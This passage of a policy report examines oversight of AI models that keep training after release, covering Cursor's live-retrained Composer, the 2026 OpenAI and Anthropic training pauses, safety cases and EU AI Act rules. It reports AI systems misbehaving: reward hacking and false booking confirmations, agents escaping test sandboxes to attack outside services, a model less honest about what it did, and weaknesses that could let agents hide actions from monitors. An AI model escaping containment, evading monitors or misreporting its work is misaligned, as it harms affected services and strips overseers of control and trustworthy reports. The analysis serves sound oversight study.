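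The argument also depends on a condition that Jackson and colleagues state, that the reward "truly captures what users want". But Composer gets most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, while a security hole or unmaintainable code might cause no trouble for months. By then, hundreds of later checkpoints could have learned from the user's initial satisfaction. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, false booking confirmations likewise earned rewards because users were satisfied at first.

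So Cursor is probably right about failures that users notice at once and wrong about those they can't see. Even when users do notice a hack, they have already received bad work. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which supplies infrastructure for Composer's training, acknowledged on the podcast that live training effectively puts users in A/B tests and so requires a higher minimum standard than simulation.

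### How much decline the release gate can miss

Cursor checks each checkpoint for "significant regressions", but it hasn't said publicly how large a drop counts as significant or how many tasks its test suites contain.

Suppose a test suite has 1,000 tasks and a model has an independent 90% chance of passing each one. The model's score has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points, and the difference between two versions' scores has a standard error of 1.34 points. By the usual convention, a drop is statistically significant only if it exceeds 1.96 times that second figure, or about 2.6 points. A true drop of 2.6 points would be detected only half the time, because the measured drop is as likely to be smaller than the true one as larger. A true drop would have to be about 3.8 points to be detected 80% of the time.

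Suppose every checkpoint is 0.1 point worse than the one before. After 30 checkpoints, or just over six days, the model has lost 3 points. The table compares two gates, one that checks each version against its predecessor and one that checks it against the version from the first day. Both raise an alarm when the measured drop exceeds 2.6 points.

| Checkpoints since the start | True loss | Chance of alarm, against previous version | Chance of alarm, against fixed baseline |
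|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 point | 4% | 12% |
| 20 | 2 points | 4% | 33% |
| 30 | 3 points | 5% | 60% |
| 40 | 4 points | 5% | 83% |

A stable model would set off the alarm 2.5% of the time by chance, so the comparison with the previous version barely distinguishes steady decline from no decline. Enlarging the suite isn't realistic, because catching a single drop of 0.1 point even half the time would take about 690,000 tasks. Comparing each version with a fixed baseline works better because the losses add up. Cursor could also run the baseline version ten times to measure its score more precisely. It could then lower the alarm threshold while keeping the false-alarm rate at 2.5%, which would raise the chance of an alarm at checkpoint 30 from 60% to about 83%.

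But frequent testing also produces more false alarms. With a 2.5% false-alarm rate, thirty comparisons over six days give slightly better than even odds of at least one, even if the model never gets worse. This treats the comparisons as independent, which isn't quite true when they share a single baseline run, since a lucky baseline score makes every later version look bad. A company that ran six suites on every checkpoint should expect four or five false alarms in that time. If engineers investigate all of them, releases fall behind the five-hour schedule, and if they get used to dismissing them, the gate no longer stops bad versions. Raising the threshold to 4.2 points would keep the risk of any false alarm over the 30 comparisons to about 2.5%, but the gate would then catch the 3-point loss only a fifth of the time.

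A better compromise is to run both versions on the same tasks and look only at those where their results differ. In the example, two independent runs would disagree on 18% of tasks. If the two versions disagreed on only 4%, the smallest significant drop would fall from 2.6 points to about 1.2. Repeating the suite also helps. Four passes would halve the 2.6 points, and *Composer 2 Technical Report* says that Cursor averages its CursorBench results over multiple passes. Cursor's real gate may therefore be much more sensitive than the one in the invented example, but a check against only the previous version would still miss a slow enough decline.

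Cursor also keeps revising CursorBench to match what developers now ask of agents. This is sensible, but it soon makes old scores useless as baselines. To compare a new model with an old one, Cursor would have to keep the old model and rerun it on each new edition of the test.

A more basic limit is that a test suite can only catch the problems it tests for. Besides CursorBench, Cursor has tests for ambiguous prompts, instruction-following, unwanted edits, code quality and interruptions. These fit the two disclosed hacks fairly well, but none specifically tests for security flaws. Cursor runs its evaluations with the production version of its software and is highly confident that they reproduce what users see. That confidence seems a little too high if models can sometimes recognise a simulation, as Cassano's remark about simulated environments suggests.

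*Composer 2 Technical Report* claimed that CursorBench tasks, which came from Cursor's own sessions, completely avoided contamination, the leaking of test material into training data. Four months later, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* disclosed that an earlier snapshot of the company's codebase had accidentally gone into Grok 4.5's training data. This gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench, and Cursor left the benchmark out of its published results.

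### What an auditor would need

Someone investigating a bad answer would first have to find out which of that day's versions produced it. The name "Composer 1.5" covered a series of checkpoints, so an auditor needs a log that links each session to a checkpoint. Jackson and colleagues mention the idea of tailoring Composer to particular organisations. If Cursor did this, auditors would have more to track, because several series of versions would be in use at once.

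The auditor would also need the reward code and its full history, similar to the "reward reports" that some researchers have proposed. That history has to include the data filters, because a rule about which examples to discard caused the broken tool calls, and an auditor who read only the reward function could have missed it.

Every checkpoint, including those rejected, should have a record of its evaluation results, the edition of the suite used and the threshold for passing. If the gate has rejected 40 versions out of 1,000, it is affecting which versions are released. If it has never rejected one, either training is very reliable or the threshold is too loose, and Cursor has published nothing that would show which.

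An auditor would want each version's weights as well as its test scores, in order to run tests that nobody had thought of at the time. Cursor saved Composer 2's weights at each step of its main training run, but it hasn't disclosed whether it keeps the checkpoints from the live loop. Storing them looks affordable. A full copy takes about a terabyte, so a year of new versions every five hours would take roughly 1,750 terabytes, but the difference between one training step and the next compresses to a handful of gigabytes. At ten gigabytes each, a year's differences would fit in under 18 terabytes, though the true figure may be higher because live updates take larger steps.

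Cursor could probably restore an old version much faster than OpenAI, which needed about a day for GPT-4o. Dzhulgakov says that in Composer's training system, sending new weights to a distant data centre usually takes less than a minute, and swapping them in pauses the server for about 30 seconds. The live loop uses the same technology. But the harm to users starts with the first bad output, before anyone decides to roll back. In the invented example, the decline could easily go unnoticed for a week. An auditor should ask when each problem began, when staff noticed it and when users got a sound version back. Cursor gives none of these dates for either reward hack.

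A requirement that auditors be able to repeat an update exactly would be harder to meet. They would need the user interactions that went into the update, and keeping those conflicts with users' interest in having them deleted.

### What users agree to

Cursor's main control is a setting called Privacy Mode. According to the June 2026 version of Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company doesn't train on customers' data when the setting is on. When it is off, Cursor may store code, prompts and editor actions and use them to train its models. Cursor's *Privacy Policy* seems stricter. It rules out training on what users type and what the models suggest unless the user has explicitly agreed, has reported the exchange to Cursor, or has triggered a security review.

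Much then depends on how users agree to share their data. One user on Cursor's forum noted in *What are the default privacy settings for different plans?* that free accounts start on "Share Data". Another complained in *Privacy mode settings don't show until you log in* that sharing is on from installation, but the setting to turn it off appears only after login. These are two users' reports, and Cursor may have changed the process since.

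In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people, which would normally include prompts and editor actions linked to an account, but not much of the code itself. Training on such data needs a legal basis, most likely consent or the company's legitimate interests. Consent requires a clear affirmative act, so a setting that is on by default would not be enough by itself. Relying on legitimate interests does not require an opt-in, but the company has to weigh its interests against those of the people affected, who have a right to object. A codebase may also contain details of people who have never used Cursor, such as customers in a test database, and they cannot opt out through its settings.

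The GDPR also requires companies to tell people the purpose and legal basis of the processing. ConductAtlas' *Inputs Not Used for Model Training*, a largely machine-written record of changes to Cursor's terms, reports that around 1 October 2026 Cursor removed the section of its policy that set out its legal bases for particular jurisdictions. If the record is right and no other notice gives this information, European users can't easily tell which of the two bases Cursor relies on.

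Users can withdraw their consent, but under both Cursor's policy and the GDPR, this doesn't affect the lawfulness of earlier processing. When a new version can ship every five hours, a user's reaction in the morning may have changed the model's weights by evening, and deleting the stored record doesn't undo that change. Whether a right to erasure could apply to the weights depends on whether the model itself contains personal data, which European regulators want assessed case by case.

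Refusing to share data also has a limited effect, because Privacy Mode keeps a user's data out of training but doesn't guarantee a stable model. Someone who turns it on and uses Auto presumably still gets the latest model from the training loop. The June data-use page mentioned neither frequent retraining nor A/B tests, so a user would have to read Cursor's research blog to learn about them. Employees may have even less say, because the privacy policy doesn't cover employer-provided accounts, which fall under Cursor's contract with the employer.

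Cursor's user data now also helps train models for work other than coding. Grok 4.5, which Cursor trained jointly with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and released in July 2026, is meant for finance and legal work as well as software. It was trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including users' interactions with their code. Cursor's undated listing in Slack's app directory says that data from users without Privacy Mode is "never for third-party training", and SpaceXAI's parent company had not yet completed its purchase of Cursor when the model was released. A joint model may count as Cursor's own, so this doesn't show that Cursor broke its promise. But programmers who agreed to let their data improve a coding assistant might reasonably not have expected it to train a general model.

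Cursor has continued to change its terms. In July, it added a reference to SpaceXAI to its data-use page and replaced the names of infrastructure companies with general wording, according to ConductAtlas (2026). Cursor edited the page again in August and September, according to ConductAtlas' *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview* (2026). The current privacy policy lets Cursor share personal data with companies under common control, which now include SpaceX's companies.

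### After SpaceX, and outside Cursor

Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had completed the purchase. Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* gives the price as $60 billion. The announcement doesn't mention the live loop. The last clear sign that the loop was running is Cassano's interview from the spring, a few weeks after the launch of Composer 2. He said then that Cursor was shipping a new version every few hours, but he expected the interval to lengthen eventually because agents that work for hours on a task produce feedback less often.

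It is uncertain whether anyone still retrains Composer every few hours. In July Cursor said that it would keep offering Composer 2.5 and release more models of that size, so there is still a product to retrain this way. Cursor reports that the joint line has since reached Grok 4.7, but for Grok 4.5 it described reinforcement learning on specially constructed problems, not on live users. Moving this retraining to Grok would matter more, because a general-purpose model would then be learning continuously from its users, but there is no public evidence of that.

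No other company seems to have described retraining a model of this size and returning it to the same users within hours, though several collect the data needed to do so. GitHub may train on the Copilot suggestions that individual users accept or modify, unless they opt out. Anthropic's *Data usage* says that the company trains new Claude models on data from consumer accounts, including coding sessions, when a setting allows it. JetBrains (2025), which makes code editors, trains on detailed usage data only with explicit permission and leaves sharing off by default except on non-commercial licences. All three treat business customers separately.

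## The 2026 training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic: oversight of the training itself

The release checks on GPT-4o and Composer began after training had produced a new version. But in 2026, OpenAI's models caused trouble while the company was still testing or training them. OpenAI responded by stopping parts of its reinforcement learning, and Anthropic also paused some of its training.

### Harm before release

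An agent such as Composer trains by running commands, so a badly contained attempt at a task can affect real systems, whereas a model training on mathematics produces only text.

Rare behaviour matters because training involves so many attempts. The longest run in the scaling study by Khatri and colleagues produced about 5.7 million answers. If those had been attempts at agent tasks, a behaviour that occurs once in a million attempts would have occurred five or six times. If it also earned a high reward, training would have made it more common.

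Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and four other services. The agents were taking a test of cyberattack skills, so the harm occurred during an evaluation, not during training. The difference matters little for oversight, because in both cases the model acts before the developer decides whether to release it. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

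The second incident did happen during training. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI says it contained the incident.

### The pauses in order

OpenAI had already made a smaller pause before it traced the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended staff access to a model trained for long tasks after seeing failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI restored limited access after it added new tests, improved the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and began monitoring whole sequences of actions.

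In August, after the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes these decisions to the attack and to early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI classes this capability as "Critical".

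OpenAI made the decision itself, and the announcement doesn't name the person or committee responsible. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The policy requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level. This requirement covered Astra, but Astra had no part in the July attack.

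A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the US administration of its plan to delay Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August. The public did not learn of the two-week training pause until 18 August, by which time it seems to have been over.

Training jobs had to meet stricter rules on isolation and monitoring before they could resume. OpenAI had not previously monitored every training run that used tools. Under the new system, detectors check a model's internal activity as the model produces each token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that an alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity, so up to an hour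 could pass between detection and a pause. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and disclosed this four days later in *Path to Astra* (2026). It had said that smaller runs would first have to provide more evidence of alignment, but it didn't publish a passing score. It did report that in a test modelled on the July attack, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to compromise the surrounding security systems in 56% of trials, while Astra did so in none.

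This is a large improvement, but the post doesn't give the number of trials. Even with no attempts in 100 trials, the true rate could still be about 3%. Even a rate of one in 10,000 would mean more than 500 attempts in a run of 5.7 million. The delayed runs were also for future versions of Astra, which might behave differently from the version tested.

Anthropic announced its own pause on 31 August, saying in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the settings in which a model attempts its training tasks) for several weeks. A month earlier, the company had disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic once had a policy of pausing training if a model's capabilities exceeded the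 company's ability to control them, but it rolled back that commitment in February, according to Axios.

The incident of 20 September came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. The company had designed its August controls so that no single compromise would open a way to the internet. A configuration error opened one, which suggests that the company had restarted too early or had not finished applying the controls. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and announced the pause within a week.

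Also in late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra for separate reasons. According to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done. It was also more likely to continue with tasks without asking permission, she said, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

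OpenAI had launched the sycophantic GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts, and GPT-5.1 Instant despite lower scores than the previous version. This time the release gate worked as intended, and a decline blocked the release. The company hopes to run more reinforcement learning on the same base model, so the next candidate will need to pass the same tests, and not just because it has learned to do well on them.

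OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on its frontier models on 1 October, after 11 days, but disclosed this only on 23 October. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

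OpenAI judged for itself that its fixes were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review earlier in the year by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, had found several new weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. By then the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

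In November OpenAI also said that its training environments no longer have live internet access and that a central control can now stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The control makes stopping a job's output faster, but a person or an automated system still has to notice the problem and give the order.

### A safety case for a training run

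On 28 September, while its training was still on hold, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

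*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied the idea to training. It said that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counted fine-tuning as development. OpenAI's guidelines cover three parts of a training run.

- **Alignment training.** The developer has to show that training isn't rewarding bad behaviour. It reviews the training data with agents and by hand, repairs tasks that a model could cheat on, and adjusts graders to penalise cheating. It also tracks how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and sets levels at which this would block the run.
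- **Containment.** The argument here is that a misbehaving model couldn't get out. Developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes, the systems that host them and any service the model could touch. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents did.
- **Monitoring.** A live system should catch known kinds of misbehaviour, even at the price of false alarms. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. The August rules had relied on staff to stop it.

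The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes a rule that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. Monitors read that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and a grader that also reads it can make it less reliable as evidence.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a task it can't solve honestly. Four succeed by cheating, and in two of those the reasoning mentions the cheating. If the grader reads the reasoning and withholds the reward from those two, training favours the two that cheat without mentioning it. After many updates, the reasoning may look innocent while the cheating continues. If the grader sees only the result, it rewards all four, and cheating becomes more common. But the monitor can still find the reasoning that mentions cheating, and staff can repair the task. The guidelines allow some increase in cheating to avoid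 training the model to hide it. This protection is probably incomplete, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the result, so training on one can change the other.

According to the journalist 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague would first write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the case and estimates the risk separately, and the training team would have to answer it. The case would then go to senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a research head or vice-president, each of whom could veto the run. The developer should have a plan ready to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case. Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's safety committee, can read the case, and auditors should get enough access to check its claims.

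The dissenting report is a good idea because the training team would have to reply to it in writing. In the GPT-4o review, the testers' unease carried no formal weight against the favourable numbers. But everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the run to go ahead. OpenAI also calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

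The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or public deployment. They could cover a frontier model that its developer retrains after release, since they apply to continuing a run as well as starting one. But they address some dangers better than others. A reward based on thumbs-up ratings that teaches a model to flatter users would pass every containment test, because flattery doesn't involve escaping containment. The case for such a run would fail only if reviewers questioned the reward itself.

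### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, with access like that of its employees. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It is less clear how far Anthropic has carried out its pledge.

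| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
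| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

METR's assignment matters most for ongoing training because METR examines the run itself. It can sample checkpoints, the model's training attempts and the monitoring records, and can choose what to investigate within the agreed limits. It might therefore catch a problem that a test of the finished model would miss.

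However, assessors have much less access than employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more staff.

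Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the company under assessment has too much say over what the assessors examine. It also reports that in the earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and a researcher from another organisation had only six days on site. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Wider access would help little without more time and better tools.

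The terms for publication look stronger. Apollo's agreement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lets OpenAI ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo may report that.

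thezvi also points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This seems the most serious omission. An outsider could find a flaw in a model without learning whether staff obeyed the 30-minute rule or whether anyone answered the dissenting report. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, and who had worked closely on the METR investigation, consider the programme a retreat from Altman's promise.

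### Three gaps in the rules

Existing law provides little oversight of the training itself. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined EU and US rules as they stood in January, along with a federal bill, and found three gaps in how they treat models that companies use internally.

The EU AI Act doesn't make clear when research ends and regulated use begins. It exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, but its definition of "putting into service" includes a company's own use. California and New York address internal use directly. They require a company to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but they don't define "extensively". The federal bill would prohibit developers from deploying a model without complying, but it counts only release outside the developer's custody as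 deployment.

A training run may fall even further outside the rules. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as using a working system within the company, as distinct from developing it. The model that reached a chatbot in September was still in training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its duties under Californian and EU law, covers models it has deployed externally and "in some cases" internally.

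Internal models can change daily without a release to prompt a new assessment. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models asks for reassessment when a company has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier safety justification no longer holds, so the company decides whether a change is big enough to require reassessment. The state laws add quarterly summaries but also let developers set their own criteria for a substantial change. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that is assessed in January, fine-tuned every day in February, and could be substantially different by March, though no single change had seemed important. Testing each Composer checkpoint only against the previous one has the same weakness.

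Regulators lack information about internal models, which don't generate the complaints and outside research that public models do. They may have the power to demand documents, but they first have to know which model to ask about. The quarterly summaries don't include the underlying test data. State laws set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but a report of an accident doesn't show regulators the weeks of training that led to it. The July attack became public because it hit an outside company. An escape that harmed nobody might never have become known unless the developer or its staff disclosed it.

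Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does, such as whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure, rather than on whether its developer calls the work research. Regulators would then have to rely on companies to describe their systems accurately. A fixed limit on computing use would be easier to verify, but it might miss dangerous systems or burden harmless ones.

### Binding rules or developers' judgement

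The best argument for leaving decisions about training to developers is that they know their systems and can change the rules quickly. Within three months, OpenAI went from expecting staff to pause a run to installing a central control that works in seconds. A statute that prescribed the August arrangement would already look dated. Broad rules could also hamper ordinary research, and a government would need secure facilities and skilled staff before it could judge a training run. The companies also stopped work voluntarily, even though this put them at some disadvantage.

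The main argument for binding rules is that a company that pauses training can fall behind its competitors. OpenAI says that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company in that position has a reason to restart early and to treat uncertain evidence as a sign that restarting is safe. A rule that applied to all its competitors would weaken that incentive.

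The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, doesn't change this much. According to press reports at the time, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It has had some effect, since ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports OpenAI as saying that its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a signatory could narrow an auditor's access without breaking any law.

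The companies now say they want common rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a joint standards body by early 2027, and Amodei has proposed legislation on the pace of frontier development. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed shared limits on capability. Each company would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before its model crosses a limit. They do not specify who would enforce the limits.

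They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is poorly suited to reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable at a task without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories, InfoCom reports. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. The proposal would combine perplexity with other evaluations, and limits on a model that keeps learning by reinforcement would have to depend mostly on those.

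Federal legislation could also preserve the existing gaps. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework from OpenAI that would turn recent state laws into federal law and bar the states from making their own. If Congress copied the California and New York provisions unchanged, the undefined term "extensively" would apply nationwide, and no state could fix it.

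For now, the main legal pressure on developers comes after harm has occurred. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court can punish a failure, but it could judge that failure better if the developer had been required to write down, before the training run, why it thought the run was safe.

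On balance, the 2026 pauses support a binding rule on procedure that leaves most of the engineering to developers. The law could require companies to write a safety case before training a frontier model with tools, to notify a regulator promptly when they stop or restart a run for safety reasons, and to have an outside party check the fixes. Such a rule might not have prevented the September incident, but a regulator would have learned of the October restart three weeks before the public did, and someone other than OpenAI would have had to confirm that the fixes worked.

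## Approving changes in advance: EU high-risk systems and US medical devices

Under OpenAI's proposal for safety cases, the company that wants to continue a training run would also judge whether the run is safe. Product-safety law works differently. Before a product goes on sale, its maker describes the changes it expects, and the assessment covers those changes along with the product. A later change needs a new assessment only if it falls outside the described range.

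For AI that learns after release, the EU AI Act applies this idea to "high-risk" systems, such as tools for hiring or credit scoring, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies it to medical devices. Neither scheme is meant for ordinary chatbots or coding assistants, so the GPT-4o update and Composer would normally fall outside both.

The usual alternative is to approve a frozen product. *Europe's Regulatory Approach to Continuous Learning AI*, which von Mühlenen, Haase and Doorn wrote while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, explained that European device rules certified AI software in a fixed state and had no specific provisions for continuous learning. If a manufacturer substantially changed its software by retraining it after sale, an outside body had to review it again.

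### When a change becomes a substantial modification

Before a provider puts a high-risk system on the EU market, it must complete a conformity assessment. This means showing that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23), in the current wording set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as a change after release that meets two conditions:

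- The initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the requirements, or it alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

A planned change, even a large one, is therefore not a substantial modification. Much depends on which changes the provider documented at the start.

When a system continues to learn after release, Article 43(4) does not treat changes to the system and its performance as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Annex IV of the Act requires that documentation to describe the planned changes in detail, along with the technical measures that will keep the system compliant.

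The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's preamble, adds that the provider must also have assessed the changes at the time of the conformity assessment. A recital guides interpretation and doesn't create duties by itself, but this addition matters because assessing a range of changes, unlike describing it, requires evidence that a system at the edge of the range would still comply.

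The recital describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". This fits a continuous loop better than training in batches, where people decide when to release each version. A provider that trains in batches might not qualify for the special rule in Article 43(4), but it can probably reach the same result through the general definition, which already excludes changes planned in the initial assessment.

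Under Article 25(1)(b), a deployer or other third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties, including the new assessment. The original provider must normally supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. An employer could become a provider without intending to if it bought a hiring tool and kept training it on its recruiters' choices in ways the vendor had not planned.

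The original provider might not find out that a third party has modified its system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper by Daniel Schnurr for the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), points out that the Act doesn't appear to require the third party to tell the provider.

### Duties that continue after release

The exception for planned changes only removes the need for a new assessment. The system must still meet the Act's requirements, and Article 15 requires its accuracy and robustness to remain consistent throughout its life. Providers must also state accuracy levels in the instructions for use, which could be difficult if those levels change every month.

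Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, partly to help identify situations that could result in a substantial modification. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and providers must keep technical documentation for ten years. But the Act doesn't expressly require each log entry to identify the checkpoint that produced an output, or the provider to keep old weights. If a system's performance declined slowly over a year, the earliest logs might be gone before anyone noticed.

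Article 15(4) is the only one of these continuing duties written specifically for systems that learn. It requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and to address any such feedback loops with "appropriate mitigation measures", which the Act doesn't specify.

Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects and analyses performance data throughout the system's life to check that it still complies. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. If a provider has reason to think that its system no longer complies, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately. For a system that keeps learning, the obvious correction is to roll back to an earlier version, if the provider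 has kept one that complied.

Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The deadline is shorter for deaths and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool could qualify. Discrimination is rarely evident from a single rejected application, so a provider might become aware of it only after comparing thousands of results.

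Article 73 also requires a provider investigating a serious incident to inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The rule seems to be written for deliberate changes, but routine retraining could destroy the same evidence. A provider with a training loop as fast as Composer's would be wise to stop training and save the current checkpoint as soon as it suspects a serious incident.

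### Later dates and missing guidance

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

A system already on the market by the relevant date falls under these rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. This adds a second threshold, "significant change in design", to that of "substantial modification". Suppose a company releases a hiring tool in November 2027 and retrains it every month. The company could argue that retraining changes the weights but not the design. A regulator could answer that the weights are part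 of the design because they determine most of what a learned model does. If the company's argument succeeded, the tool could stay outside the high-risk rules for years while its behaviour moved far from that of the original version.

The Commission's guidelines don't settle the question. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. These cover only classification, with guidance on compliance to follow (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). CERRE reported in June that the Commission's AI Office was preparing guidelines on substantial modification. According to Legal 500, the Commission had not adopted the final classification guidelines by 20 November. The guidelines on substantial modification don't seem to have appeared either.

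CERRE has proposed what they should contain. It suggests that a change is likely to affect compliance in any of three cases:

- It adds functions that create new or greater risks.
- It significantly affects how well the system performs its task.
- It significantly affects other qualities, such as bias, robustness or interpretability.

To help companies apply these criteria, CERRE also proposes lists of changes that do and don't qualify, numerical thresholds where feasible, and a typology of changes to the model, the surrounding system, its safeguards and the organisation that oversees it. The changes to the model include "post-training on new human feedback", so ongoing reinforcement learning would be an obvious subject for the guidelines. The typology also includes changes that don't involve retraining, such as those to system prompts and output filters.

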